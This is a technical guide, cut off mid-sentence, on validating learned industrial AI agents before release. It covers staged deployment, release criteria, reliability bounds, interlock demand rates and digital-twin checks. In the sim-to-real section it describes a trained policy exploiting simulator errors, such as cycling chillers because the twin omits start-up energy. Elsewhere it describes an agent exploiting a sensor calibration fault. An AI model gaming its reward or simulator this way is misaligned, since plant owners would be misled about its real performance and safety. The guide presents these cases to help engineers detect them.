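# Validating the Learned Behaviour of Industrial AI Agents Before Release

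## Industrial agents and the stages of validation

An industrial AI agent is software that uses measurements or records from a plant to decide, for example, how cold the chilled water should be, where a robot's gripper moves, which order runs first, or which machine most likely caused a defect. Conventional automation makes similar decisions, but engineers write its rules and can find the line responsible when it does something odd. An agent learns its behaviour by training on data or in a simulation, and nobody has written that behaviour down. Validation before release means finding out whether the behaviour is good enough to run a particular plant, using evidence that someone other than the developer can check.

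Two terms recur in that work. The policy is the learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) distinguish a policy from a fixed sequence of actions because a policy gives an action for any state the plant may be in, including states nobody has tried. The baseline controller is whatever the agent would replace, whether programmed rules, a conventional controller or a person at a console. The agent is judged against this baseline, so a weak one can make a mediocre agent look good.

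### The layers of plant control

Automated plants depend on control loops. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, lists their parts: a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor acts on the process. The setpoint is the target value that the loop maintains, such as a water temperature of 7 °C.

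Most of these loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If *e* is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the controller's output is

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

so it responds to the present error, to the error that has built up, and to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune a loop by choosing the three constants. The calculation often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the equipment.

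An operator or a table of rules may choose the setpoints. More elaborate plants often use model predictive control, the best-known form of advanced process control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines model predictive control as repeatedly solving a control problem over a limited horizon with an explicit model of the process. The controller predicts the next stretch of operation, works out the best series of moves, makes the first one, and starts again with fresh measurements.

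A distributed control system connects the layers across a site. Its supervisory controller sends setpoints to the field controllers and collects data from them. Operators monitor this on screens, where they can also change setpoints and adjust the controllers' parameters.

An interlock is an independent protection that stops or limits equipment when a measured value passes a fixed limit, for instance by shutting a fuel valve when pressure climbs too high. According to NIST, such safety systems are often separate from the ordinary controls, so that they keep working if the controls fail, but some modern ones exchange information with the control system. Validation should therefore include checking the separation on the actual plant. A working interlock is also little evidence that an agent performs well, because an agent that trips it every week is useless even if it causes no accident.

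### Where an agent usually sits

Most agents that control equipment choose setpoints and leave the existing control loops to maintain them. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical example, a cooling agent that Google and DeepMind built with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. Every five minutes, the agent picked 12 values for a chiller plant, including a water temperature between 40 and 52 °F for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. The building's own system checked each choice for safety and could change it before passing it on.

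*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The agent overwrote only the supervisory rules on the PLC, while local control continued to sequence the pumps and valves and regulate temperature.

Placing the agent above the lower control loops limits the harm a bad decision can do, because those loops still smooth the response. It also means that any test covers the agent together with everything beneath it. If a technician retunes a PID loop, the same setpoint produces a different result. During Luo and colleagues' live trials, the software that turned the agent's choices into equipment commands changed several times.

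There are exceptions at the lower levels. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a learned policy replaces the usual PID controller and directly controls the speed of a real loader. It followed a varying speed command with a delay of about 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for the PID controller. An agent at this level has no slower loop beneath it to compensate for its mistakes. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, so far only in simulation, in which the agent searches for good parameters that an ordinary PID controller then uses.

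Official guidance is more cautious than any of these designs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI uses at each level of a plant. Those for the operating levels are mostly prediction, fault detection and advice to operators. Under the guidance, owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

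### Three kinds of agent

A reinforcement-learning controller learns from a reward, a number that scores each step. For the chiller agent, Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy the plant consumed in five minutes. At each step the agent read 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Neural networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities with limits, such as water temperatures. The agent discarded the combinations likely to break a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. One time in twenty it tried a promising but less certain combination in order to learn. The networks retrained daily, which changed the policy slightly each time, so validation of such an agent has to cover the retraining procedure as well as any single version.

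A robot policy trained from demonstrations needs no reward. Suppose an arm must lift a circuit board from a tray and seat it in a test fixture. A person steers the arm through the task a few hundred times while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the movements the person commanded. A neural network is then trained to predict the person's next movement from the current images and positions, and its predictions drive the arm on the production line. The predictions tend to be good in situations close to the recorded ones, but a small error can carry the arm into a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, where the next prediction is worse.

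Language-model agents work with text, images and database queries, and act by calling tools, or sending requests to other software. NVIDIA (2026) describes a reference design for a circuit-board line. After an alert from an optical inspection machine, the agent orders a second inspection, arranges for a robot to take the board to rework, and has a specialist agent search the line's data for the cause. The output is a report with a recommended correction, and developers define which decisions an operator must review. This vendor's account of a design illustrates the job but isn't evidence of how often such an agent finds the right cause. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers, and advises that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

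### What acceptance tests leave open

Plants already have a routine for accepting new equipment. In a factory acceptance test, the supplier demonstrates the equipment at its own works before shipping it. In a site acceptance test, engineers check it again after it has been installed and connected to the real plant. Both tests follow a written specification line by line, checking that each input produces the expected output.

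Much of an agent's software can be tested this way. A tester can check that the system refuses a setpoint outside its permitted range, that a decision arrives in time (the chiller agent had one minute), and that the off switch returns control to the old rules. The chiller agent also had 59 limits on its actions, all of which software can guarantee.

The learned part is harder, as an episode from the same project shows. The chilled water supply had an upper limit of 45 °F. Because of a calibration error, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the supply pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which delivered water at 45 °F on the supply sensor and met the limit. No engineer had specified this behaviour, which was correct and saved effort but depended on a fault. If a technician brought the two sensors into agreement, a 47 °F setpoint would deliver water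 2 °F over the limit until the agent was retrained. A specification written in advance would be unlikely to cover either the sensor mismatch or its correction.

A tester also cannot try every case. Fifty measurements with only two levels each, high and low, make more than 10^15 combinations. Conventional controllers also have too many combinations to test, but an engineer can read their rules and reason about the untested ones. An engineer mostly can't do this with a neural network, so the evidence has to come from observing the policy across its operating range, which is the stated set of loads, weather and equipment states for which it is to be approved. A short test can cover an unrepresentative part of that range. Luo and colleagues measured larger energy savings in cool weather and at low load than in hot weather at high load, so a one-day trial could have overstated or understated the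 agent's savings.

Engineers distinguish between verification, validation and approval. Verification checks whether the system meets its written specification. Validation checks whether it does the intended job in the intended plant. Approval is a decision by an accountable person to put it into service, on stated conditions and with the remaining risk in view. The Darmstadt agent shows how verification and validation can give different results. It ran stably on the real heating network, with a safeguard that restored the old rules whenever temperatures left their limits, but Lademann and colleagues found that it kept the heat supply at its target temperature less well than those rules did. A good verification report would have been accurate but would not have covered this shortfall.

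### The usual stages

No single test is enough to validate an agent, so projects gather evidence in stages and give the agent more influence over the plant at each one. CISA recommends the same general order, starting with purpose-built test systems, then moving to more realistic ones that include real hardware, and testing in production only after sufficient testing elsewhere.

In shadow mode the agent receives live data, and the system logs its decisions without carrying them out. In advisory mode the agent recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. In closed-loop mode the agent's decisions go to the equipment without a person approving each one. Control engineers also use "closed loop" in an older sense, for any controller that corrects itself by feedback. A PID loop is closed in that sense whether or not an agent is present. The fallback is the controller that takes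 over when someone switches the agent off or when the agent leaves its permitted range. Often it is the baseline controller, which stays installed.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent runs a model of the plant | Gross faults; responses to rare or dangerous conditions; a first comparison with the baseline | Performance wherever the model differs from the plant |
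| Records | Engineers run the agent on logged plant data | Handling of real sensor data, with its gaps and errors; where the agent would depart from past practice | Reliable results for actions that the logs rarely or never contain |
| Shadow mode | The agent makes decisions on live data, and the equipment ignores them | Timing, data links, breaches of action limits, disagreements with the baseline under present conditions | How the plant would have responded |
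| Advisory mode | Operators accept or reject each recommendation | Effects of the accepted recommendations; operators' objections | What the agent would do to the plant without that filter |
| Limited closed loop | The agent controls part of the plant, or a narrow range, for set periods under watch | Real effects, including those of the agent's own earlier actions; whether the fallback works | Behaviour outside the limits of the trial; rare events |
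| Full closed loop | The agent controls the plant across its approved operating range | Performance over seasons and changes of load | Performance after the plant or its sensors change |

The difference between shadow mode and advisory mode matters more than is clear from the table. Evidence about the consequences of an agent's choices accumulates only once someone carries them out, as operators can in advisory mode. Suppose an agent in shadow mode would lower the water temperature at 14:00. The baseline controller is still running the plant, so the measurements the agent receives at 14:05 result from the baseline's actions. The agent's log therefore shows what it would have done at each step, but not where a series of its own actions would have led.

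Not every project goes through every stage. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to choose cooling settings for the Frontier supercomputer. They used a digital twin, a simulation of that plant fitted to its data, and their work stays at the first stage. Lademann and colleagues found very few studies of industrial energy systems that had gone further. At the other end, an agent has run a distillation column in closed loop at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator for their chiller project. Their agent started from less than a year of records and learned the rest on the live plant, so the project relied heavily on its fallback. An operator had to flip a switch before the agent's choices took effect. Control returned to the old rules if the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action.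 Staff on either side could also end the session, and an operator then had to flip the switch again. In Darmstadt the agent resumed by itself once temperatures were back in range, which is convenient but lets the same fault recur without anyone having looked at it.

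## Setting release criteria and the amount of evidence required

Writing release criteria before testing starts prevents disputes over whether an agent passed. If the Darmstadt project had not agreed how far the temperature could stray, for example, engineers could look at the same data and disagree about whether the agent's weaker temperature control was acceptable. The criteria also determine how long the tests must run, because showing a 3% energy saving may take months, while showing that dangerous failures occur less than once every ten years on average takes decades.

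### What the criteria contain

A usable set of criteria has seven parts. The entries on the right are examples for a chiller agent similar to the one Google and Trane tested.

| Part | What to write down | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Operating range | The conditions in which the agent may be in control | Cooling load of 200 to 900 tons; at least two of three chillers available |
| Hazards | What could go wrong, and which protection deals with it | Water freezes inside a chiller; an independent low-temperature cut-out stops the machine |
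| Limits on actions | Commands the agent may never send | No chiller starts or stops more than once in two hours |
| Limits on outcomes | Measured results, with the permitted size, duration and frequency of a breach | Supply water above 45 °F for at most 15 minutes, at most twice a month |
| Baseline | The exact controller for comparison, including its settings | The existing rules, tuned and then left alone |
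| Performance measure | One quantity and how to calculate it | Electricity used per unit of cooling, compared at similar load and weather |
| Margin | How much better, or how little worse, the agent must be | At least 3% less electricity, at 95% confidence |

The operating range should be defined in quantities that the plant measures, so that software can check at every step whether the agent is still inside it. The range also determines what the tests must cover. A trial in which the load never passed 500 tons would leave more than half of the range above untested.

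Engineers can identify hazards by asking, for every action and reading, what would happen if the value were too high, too low, late, missing or stuck. Luo and colleagues found stuck sensors, physically impossible readings and gaps in their plant data. They also found sensors that reported in different units from the limits. Such a mismatch can disable a limit without anyone noticing. For example, a maximum of 45, meant in Fahrenheit, would allow water at 45 °C if the sensor reported Celsius.

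Limits work best as separate pass-or-fail tests. If a breach is only one term in an overall score, a large enough energy saving can offset it. Luo and colleagues tried to assign penalties to breaches but found it very hard to get specific values from the people who ran the buildings.

### Choosing the baseline and the margin

The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports a re-test of a learned controller that decides how many copies of a computing service to run. The re-test delayed the controller's measurements by ten seconds and compared it with two conventional controllers over the same 30 stretches of workload. The learned controller's cost was 965 units lower than that of the simple threshold rule supplied with the simulator. The same learned controller's cost was only 23 units lower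 than that of a rule equivalent to one that operators use in production, which ignores small deviations and waits before scaling down. Without the delay, the production-type rule had a lower cost than the learned controller.

The plant equivalent of the weak threshold rule is a schedule that nobody has revised for years. In the cooling project, the engineers tuned the existing rules while preparing the buildings for the agent, so the agent had to beat an improved baseline. Luo and colleagues infer that savings at an average plant would probably be larger. They may be right, but tuning alone would provide part of that larger saving. An owner deciding whether to release an agent usually needs to know how much the learning adds, which means comparing the agent with a tuned baseline. Comparing it with an untuned one measures the gain from the whole project, including the tuning.

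The margin can be a superiority margin, which requires the agent to beat the baseline by a stated amount, or a non-inferiority margin, which allows it to be slightly worse. A non-inferiority margin makes sense when the agent's benefit lies elsewhere, such as sparing operators manual valve adjustments at night. In both cases, the whole confidence interval must lie on the passing side of the margin. Suppose a trial estimates a saving of 5%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 9%. The agent passes "no more than 2% worse" and "better than the baseline", but it fails "at least 3% better" because the interval extends below 3%, even though the estimated saving is higher.

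Khilji and colleagues also show why a team should fix the details of the test in advance. Before the runs with disturbances, they wrote a timestamped document specifying the comparison controller, the measure, the size of each disturbance, the predicted direction of the effect and the statistical test. One verdict reversed at a different length of delay, and another reversed depending on whether the controller kept learning during the test. A team that chose these settings after the runs could have reported either verdict in both cases.

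### Limits that conflict with each other or with past practice

Writing limits that software can apply was slow work in the cooling project. Facility managers can recognise a problem when they see it, but they had never needed to list every possible problem in advance. The 59 limits on actions were simpler because software can enforce them. The 24 limits on readings depended on what the plant would do next, so the agent had to predict breaches, and the project tolerated small ones. Some of these limits were also complicated. For example, the ceiling for one temperature was a nested formula of maximums and minimums over six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager.

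Limits that are sensible individually can also be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose each running chiller needs at least 1,500 gallons of water a minute, loads above 600 tons need two chillers, and total flow must stay below 2,800 gallons a minute while one pump is out for repair. If a warm day pushes the load above 600 tons during the repair, the two chillers need at least 3,000 gallons a minute, so no action satisfies every limit. At several control steps, the cooling agent's filters left it no action to choose from for this reason. The engineers then had to work out which limits conflicted and which ones the building really needed.

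Other limits were too strict for the existing controller. When the engineers compared the two controllers' decisions, they found several cases where the existing controller had taken an action that the limits did not allow the agent to take. Some limits on readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. The project team relaxed limits of both kinds after discussion with Trane.

A team can find most of these problems before building the agent by applying the draft limits to a year of plant records. Time steps with no permitted action show where limits conflict, and breaches by the existing controller show which limits are either too tight or routinely ignored. The team should change limits that are too tight but keep those that protect equipment, even if the old controller often broke them, because past breaches without damage may have been luck. Relaxing a limit after the agent has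 failed it is riskiest, and the record should show who approved the change and why.

### How much a failure-free run proves

Once the criteria define a failure, a team can calculate how much evidence a clean record provides. Let *p* be the chance that one trial fails, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

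(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three is −ln 0.05, or 2.996. At 95% confidence, 60 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 5%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. For equipment that runs continuously, operating hours replace the number of trials.

Yokogawa (2022) reports that its learned controller ran a distillation column for 35 consecutive days, or 840 hours, at the Japanese plant mentioned earlier, which JSR then owned. If none of those hours contained a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/840, or about one failure every 280 hours (12 days). The run doesn't rule out an agent that fails once a month, which would have about a 32% chance of getting through 35 days without a failure. It is also unclear from the company's statement that "basically, no human intervention was required"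 whether a brief correction by an operator would have counted as a failure, so failure has to be defined first.

A single failure weakens the bound to about 4.7/n. If the column's agent had failed once, the team would have needed about 1,330 hours in total, rather than 840 failure-free hours, to support the same claim. This applies only if the team does not change the agent. If engineers repair the fault or retrain the policy, the count starts again because they have a different agent.

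Safety engineers work with much lower rates. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD) for functions that act only when something goes wrong, and a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) calculates the failure-free record needed for each level. The table gives its figures at 95% confidence for the highest failure probability or rate that each level allows.

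| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 30 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 300 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 3,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 30,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

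An agent that only saves energy has no SIL, because the levels apply to safety functions. The table applies when a hazard analysis relies on the agent itself to keep the plant safe. Even the lowest level requires 34 years of continuous operation without a dangerous failure, or about three and a half years at ten identical plants.

### Assumptions behind the bound

The calculation assumes independent trials, unchanged conditions and an unchanged policy. Plants often break all three assumptions.

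Successive hours are not independent if the same weather, feedstock or worn valve persists through many of them. The column ran from 17 January to 21 February, so the agent never controlled it in summer. If failures depend on the weather pattern, and a pattern lasts about a week, the run sampled five patterns. With no failures in five trials, up to 45% of patterns could still cause one. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusions significantly. A cautious team therefore counts distinct episodes, such as batches, start-ups or weather fronts, as well as hours.

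Ladkin and Littlewood insist that conditions are unchanged only if future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, where the operating records contain no examples of the input combination that switches the mode on. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software fails there, even though the old and new inputs are otherwise the same. They also describe software whose developer was sure it didn't depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors jammed those signals, the software soon stopped working properly. Their method also assumes that every failure is detected, which is doubtful for an agent whose mistakes may show up only as slightly lower product quality.

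The third assumption rules out a simple calculation for the cooling agent, whose networks were retrained every day. Each day's policy had at most 24 hours of experience, which could exclude only failure rates above about one in eight hours. A team can instead treat each retraining as a trial. If 45 successive daily policies ran without failure, the bound would be 3/45, so as many as one retraining in 15 could still produce a faulty policy. Freezing the policy during the test period avoids the problem, but the tested policy may not stay in service for long.

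### The case that testing cannot establish very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 made this argument in general terms. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by Butler and Finelli, considered systems whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10^-9. Observing one failure in a system that just meets this limit would take more than a million years of testing on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

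They then examined two apparent shortcuts. The first was to fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, six fixes had reduced the failure probability per input from near certainty to less than one in a thousand. Extrapolation suggested that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. Common faults appear early and rare ones remain, so each improvement takes longer than the last.

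The second shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails once in a million executions, the vote fails about three times in a trillion executions, provided the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli point out that testing cannot show this independence, because joint failures could be common enough to matter and still too rare to observe. They describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The same doubt applies to a learned agent with a learned checker. Luo and colleagues' agent averaged ten networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, so a gap in the data could make all ten wrong at once.

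Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after *t₀* hours without a failure. Under their model the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

so the odds are even that the system will run for as long again. After 840 clean hours, such an observer would give the column's agent about a 9% chance of a full year without failure. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours must first watch a billion.

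Both papers are about conventional programs, but their arguments use only observed successes and failures, so they apply equally to a neural network, for which engineers have fewer other sources of confidence. The arguments do little to rule out modest claims, however. A test of a few months can show that an agent breaches a comfort limit less than once a month. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. How much a team can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

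### Adding prior evidence

An assessor may already know how the developers worked, how the agent did in simulation and how similar agents have performed. The assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine this prior knowledge with test results, but the method normally requires a complete prior probability distribution, which assessors can rarely justify. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that using a standard "uninformative" distribution instead may add unjustified assumptions and make the result dangerously optimistic.

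Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable distribution consistent with them. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure probability is no more than ε, and wants to show that it is no more than a larger value *b*. In the worst case, the favourable part of the belief sits exactly at ε. The rest sits just above *b*, where the agent is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the agent meets the target is at least

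θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If the target is one failure in 1,000 demands and there is no prior evidence, 95% confidence that the agent meets it takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. An assessor who starts out 80% sure that the true figure is one in 10,000 or better needs about 1,730, one who is 90% sure needs 830, and one who is 95% sure needs none. An assessor who is only 50% sure needs about 3,270, slightly more than with no prior evidence, because the method makes the worst assumption about everything the prior belief leaves unstated.

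The method saves a useful amount of testing, but the stronger the starting belief, the more the result depends on that belief rather than on the tests. Reviewers should therefore examine the grounds for θ as closely as the trial. A vendor's record rarely provides sufficient grounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* comparable projects, the expected chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successful installations give 86%. That figure could be used as θ in the example only if each of the five had handled about 30,000 demands without failure, because "success" there means a failure probability of one in 10,000.

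Evidence from other conditions helps less than its volume suggests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example with autonomous vehicles. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the conservative confidence was 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raised it only to about 0.899, and adding more would have made little difference. A chemical company that moves an agent from one column to another can expect a similarly modest benefit from the evidence gathered on the first column.

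### Testing faster than real time

Another reply is to speed up the testing. Butler and Finelli accept that this can work for slow systems that a computer can test quickly, and many industrial agents are slow. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 3.6 million decisions in 300,000 hours, the 34 years of testing for SIL 1. If a simulator could run and check each decision in a tenth of a second, one computer would get through them in 100 hours, or about four days.

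Those four days provide evidence about the agent in the simulator. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt now concerned the test equipment and the test oracle, which judges whether each result is correct. If an engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits an important way for the plant to fail, simulating more years doesn't reduce that chance.

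Testers can also concentrate on rare, dangerous conditions. The failure rate from one condition is how often it occurs multiplied by the chance that the agent fails when it does. Suppose a chiller trips unexpectedly ten times a year. If the agent handles 300 realistic trips in testing without a failure, its chance of mishandling one is below 1% at 95% confidence, and trips should cause less than one failure in ten years. Observing 300 trips in live operation would take 30 years. This method needs a reliable estimate of how often chillers trip, and it leaves out any condition that nobody thought to test.

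### Relying on an independent interlock

The approach with the longest record in industry is to avoid needing such a reliable agent. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on extreme software reliability, which in practice means adding separate protection. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, a 2013 analysis showed that external protections, combined with repairing faults after they first appear, can limit the expected number of accidents. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the same problem, that testing can put an upper limit on the unsafe failure rate, but not one low enough for systems such as aircraft controls.

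Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, calculate the rate of hazardous events by multiplying the demand rate, or how often the interlock has to act, by the interlock's probability of failure on demand. If an interlock fails on 1 demand in 100 and the agent triggers it once in ten years, a hazardous event occurs about once in 1,000 years. Neither the agent nor the interlock has to be exceptionally reliable to achieve this rate.

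The figure of 1 in 100 applies only if the interlock rarely has to act. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, defines low-demand operation as no more than one demand a year. An interlock fault, such as a valve stuck open, can stay hidden until a proof test or a real demand exposes it. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ and technicians test every τ years, each fault disables the interlock for half a test interval on average, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about λτ/2. With yearly tests, a PFD of 0.01 corresponds to two hidden faults per century. The PFD is this low only if tests usually find faults before the next demand occurs.

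An agent that triggers the interlock every month reverses that order, because a demand will nearly always come first. Multiplication then no longer gives a reliable answer. If demands arrive at random at a rate *D*, and technicians repair the interlock after a failed demand, the rate of hazardous events from hidden faults is

λ [1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ)) / (Dτ)]

which levels off at λ. Other failures recur at each demand, for example if the valve is too small for some upsets, and for those the multiplication still holds. The table shows the two extremes for the same interlock.

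| How often the agent triggers the interlock | Hazardous events if each demand has its own 1% chance of failure | Hazardous events if all failures are hidden faults and tests are yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | One in 1,000 years | One in about 1,000 years |
| Once a year | One in 100 years | One in 136 years |
| Once a month | One in 8 years | One in 55 years |
| Once a week | One in 2 years | One in 51 years |

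On either assumption, triggering the interlock monthly makes the plant at least 18 times more dangerous than the designer intended when assuming one demand in ten years. An agent that raises the demand rate can also make an existing interlock non-compliant with its standard, even if nobody modifies the interlock. According to Lundteigen and colleagues, a SIL 2 function may have a single channel in low-demand service but must tolerate one hardware fault in high-demand service.

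More frequent proof tests are a limited remedy. In Lundteigen and colleagues' example of a gas flare system, raising the demand rate from two a year to 20 lowers the required PFD from 0.005 to 0.0005, which moves the function from SIL 2 to SIL 3, and raises the number of proof tests from about four a year to 36. They consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment, and suggest giving some credit for successful responses to real demands.

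The PFD also needs checking. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a pressure protection system with three transmitters and two shut-off valves. In the first calculation, the system reduces risk by a factor of 777. Allowing more fully for faults that disable several transmitters at once lowers the factor to 717, and also allowing for proof tests that miss some faults, such as a valve that closes but leaks, lowers it to 295. The factor would fall further if the protection system shared parts with the agent. For example, if an interlock reads the same temperature sensor as the agent, a drifting sensor can lead the agent into danger and keep the interlock from acting.

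The release criteria should therefore limit how often the agent triggers each interlock, and the 3/n bound applies here too. Showing at 95% confidence that an agent causes less than one demand a year takes three years without a demand. If other equipment already triggers the interlock 0.6 times a year, the agent can add only 0.4 before the total reaches one, and showing that it stays below 0.4 takes seven and a half years. At the same confidence, 840 hours without a demand supports only a limit of about 31 a year. Until more evidence exists, the safety calculation should treat the interlock as a high-demand function. Engineers can also set a tighter limit that hands control to the fallback before the interlock is triggered, as in the cooling project. Most excursions should then end before they reach the interlock, and the team can study the record of each handover.

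## Testing in simulation

Simulation lets a team test an agent against its release criteria without risking the plant, even during upsets that no owner would allow in production. The results apply to the real plant only if the simulated one responds to the agent in the same way, so the team has to test the simulator as well as the agent.

### Building a digital twin

Engineers usually build a digital twin from the physics of each component. They write a heat balance for each tank, take pump curves from the manufacturer, and connect the parts as the pipes do. Some parameters, such as heat losses, remain uncertain. To estimate them, the engineers run the model on past inputs *x* and choose the values θ that minimise the squared differences between the measurements *y* and the predictions ŷ:

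Σ (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ, θ))²

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed these steps for a data centre's cooling system. To speed up the fitting, they ran their detailed model with many combinations of control settings and trained a faster, approximate model on the results.

The twin must also contain the controls beneath the agent, because the agent will act through them. Lademann and colleagues included the supervisory rules and the local control logic in their model of the Darmstadt heating network. They point out that manufacturers often don't disclose the local control logic, so engineers must infer it from how the equipment behaves.

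Many plants will never have a good digital twin. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), of Imperial College and Shell, write that detailed dynamic models are expensive to build and maintain, slow to run, and unavailable for most chemical processes. A team without such a model has to rely more on plant records and live trials.

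The fitted values can reveal a problem. In Darmstadt, several parameters ended at the edge of the range the engineers allowed, which suggests either an error in the model or a faulty measurement. For example, if the best-fitting heat loss from a tank is the highest plausible value, heat may be escaping through a pipe that the model omits. Such a model can match past data and still respond wrongly when an agent changes the flow in that pipe.

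### Checking the twin on held-out data

Engineers should check the digital twin on plant data that they did not use for fitting. Ideally, they should hold out whole periods, such as a month with different weather, because hours next to those used for fitting are so similar to them that matching them proves little.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, compared a papermaking twin with the real mill on step responses, distributions and autocorrelation. A step response is what happens after one setting is changed and then held. Suppose the real supply temperature takes 12 minutes to settle after a new setpoint, while the simulated one takes four. The twin's daily energy use may still match the real system's, but an agent trained in the twin may correct again before its last correction has taken effect, making the real temperature swing. Comparing distributions shows whether each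 moisture level, for example, occurs as often in the twin as in the mill. Comparing autocorrelation, the correlation between a variable and its own earlier values, shows whether highs and lows last as long in the twin as in the mill.

Accumulated energy is a weaker check because errors can cancel. A twin that overestimates power by 50 kW all morning and underestimates it by 50 kW all afternoon has no error in the daily total.

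Even a small average error can matter when the expected gain is also small. Zhang and colleagues' digital twin predicted total cooling power with a mean error of 1.86%. One learned policy saved 3.08% over the existing rules and another saved 4.09%, both measured only in the twin. The difference between the two policies is smaller than the twin's mean error, so their ranking could reverse in the real data centre unless the error affects both equally.

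*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile networks, recommends assessing a digital twin by how well it ranks policies and predicts breaches of limits, as well as by its error in each variable. A plant owner can try a version of this without an agent. If operators ran the chillers on two setpoint schedules last summer, engineers can simulate both and check whether the twin correctly predicts which one used less electricity, and by how much.

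### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and in the plant. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulator and the world. An agent can perform well in the plant despite a large mismatch if its decisions don't depend on the inaccurate part of the simulator.

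Training tends to push a policy toward errors in the simulator, because exploiting them can earn reward. Suppose a digital twin omits the extra electricity that a chiller uses when it starts. Frequent starts then add no electricity use in the twin, so the agent may learn to start and stop chillers to follow the load closely. Because the old control rules rarely start a chiller, checking the twin against data recorded under those rules would show almost no error.

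An owner deciding whether to release an agent needs to know its advantage over the baseline. If *J* is operating cost, the twin's error in that advantage is

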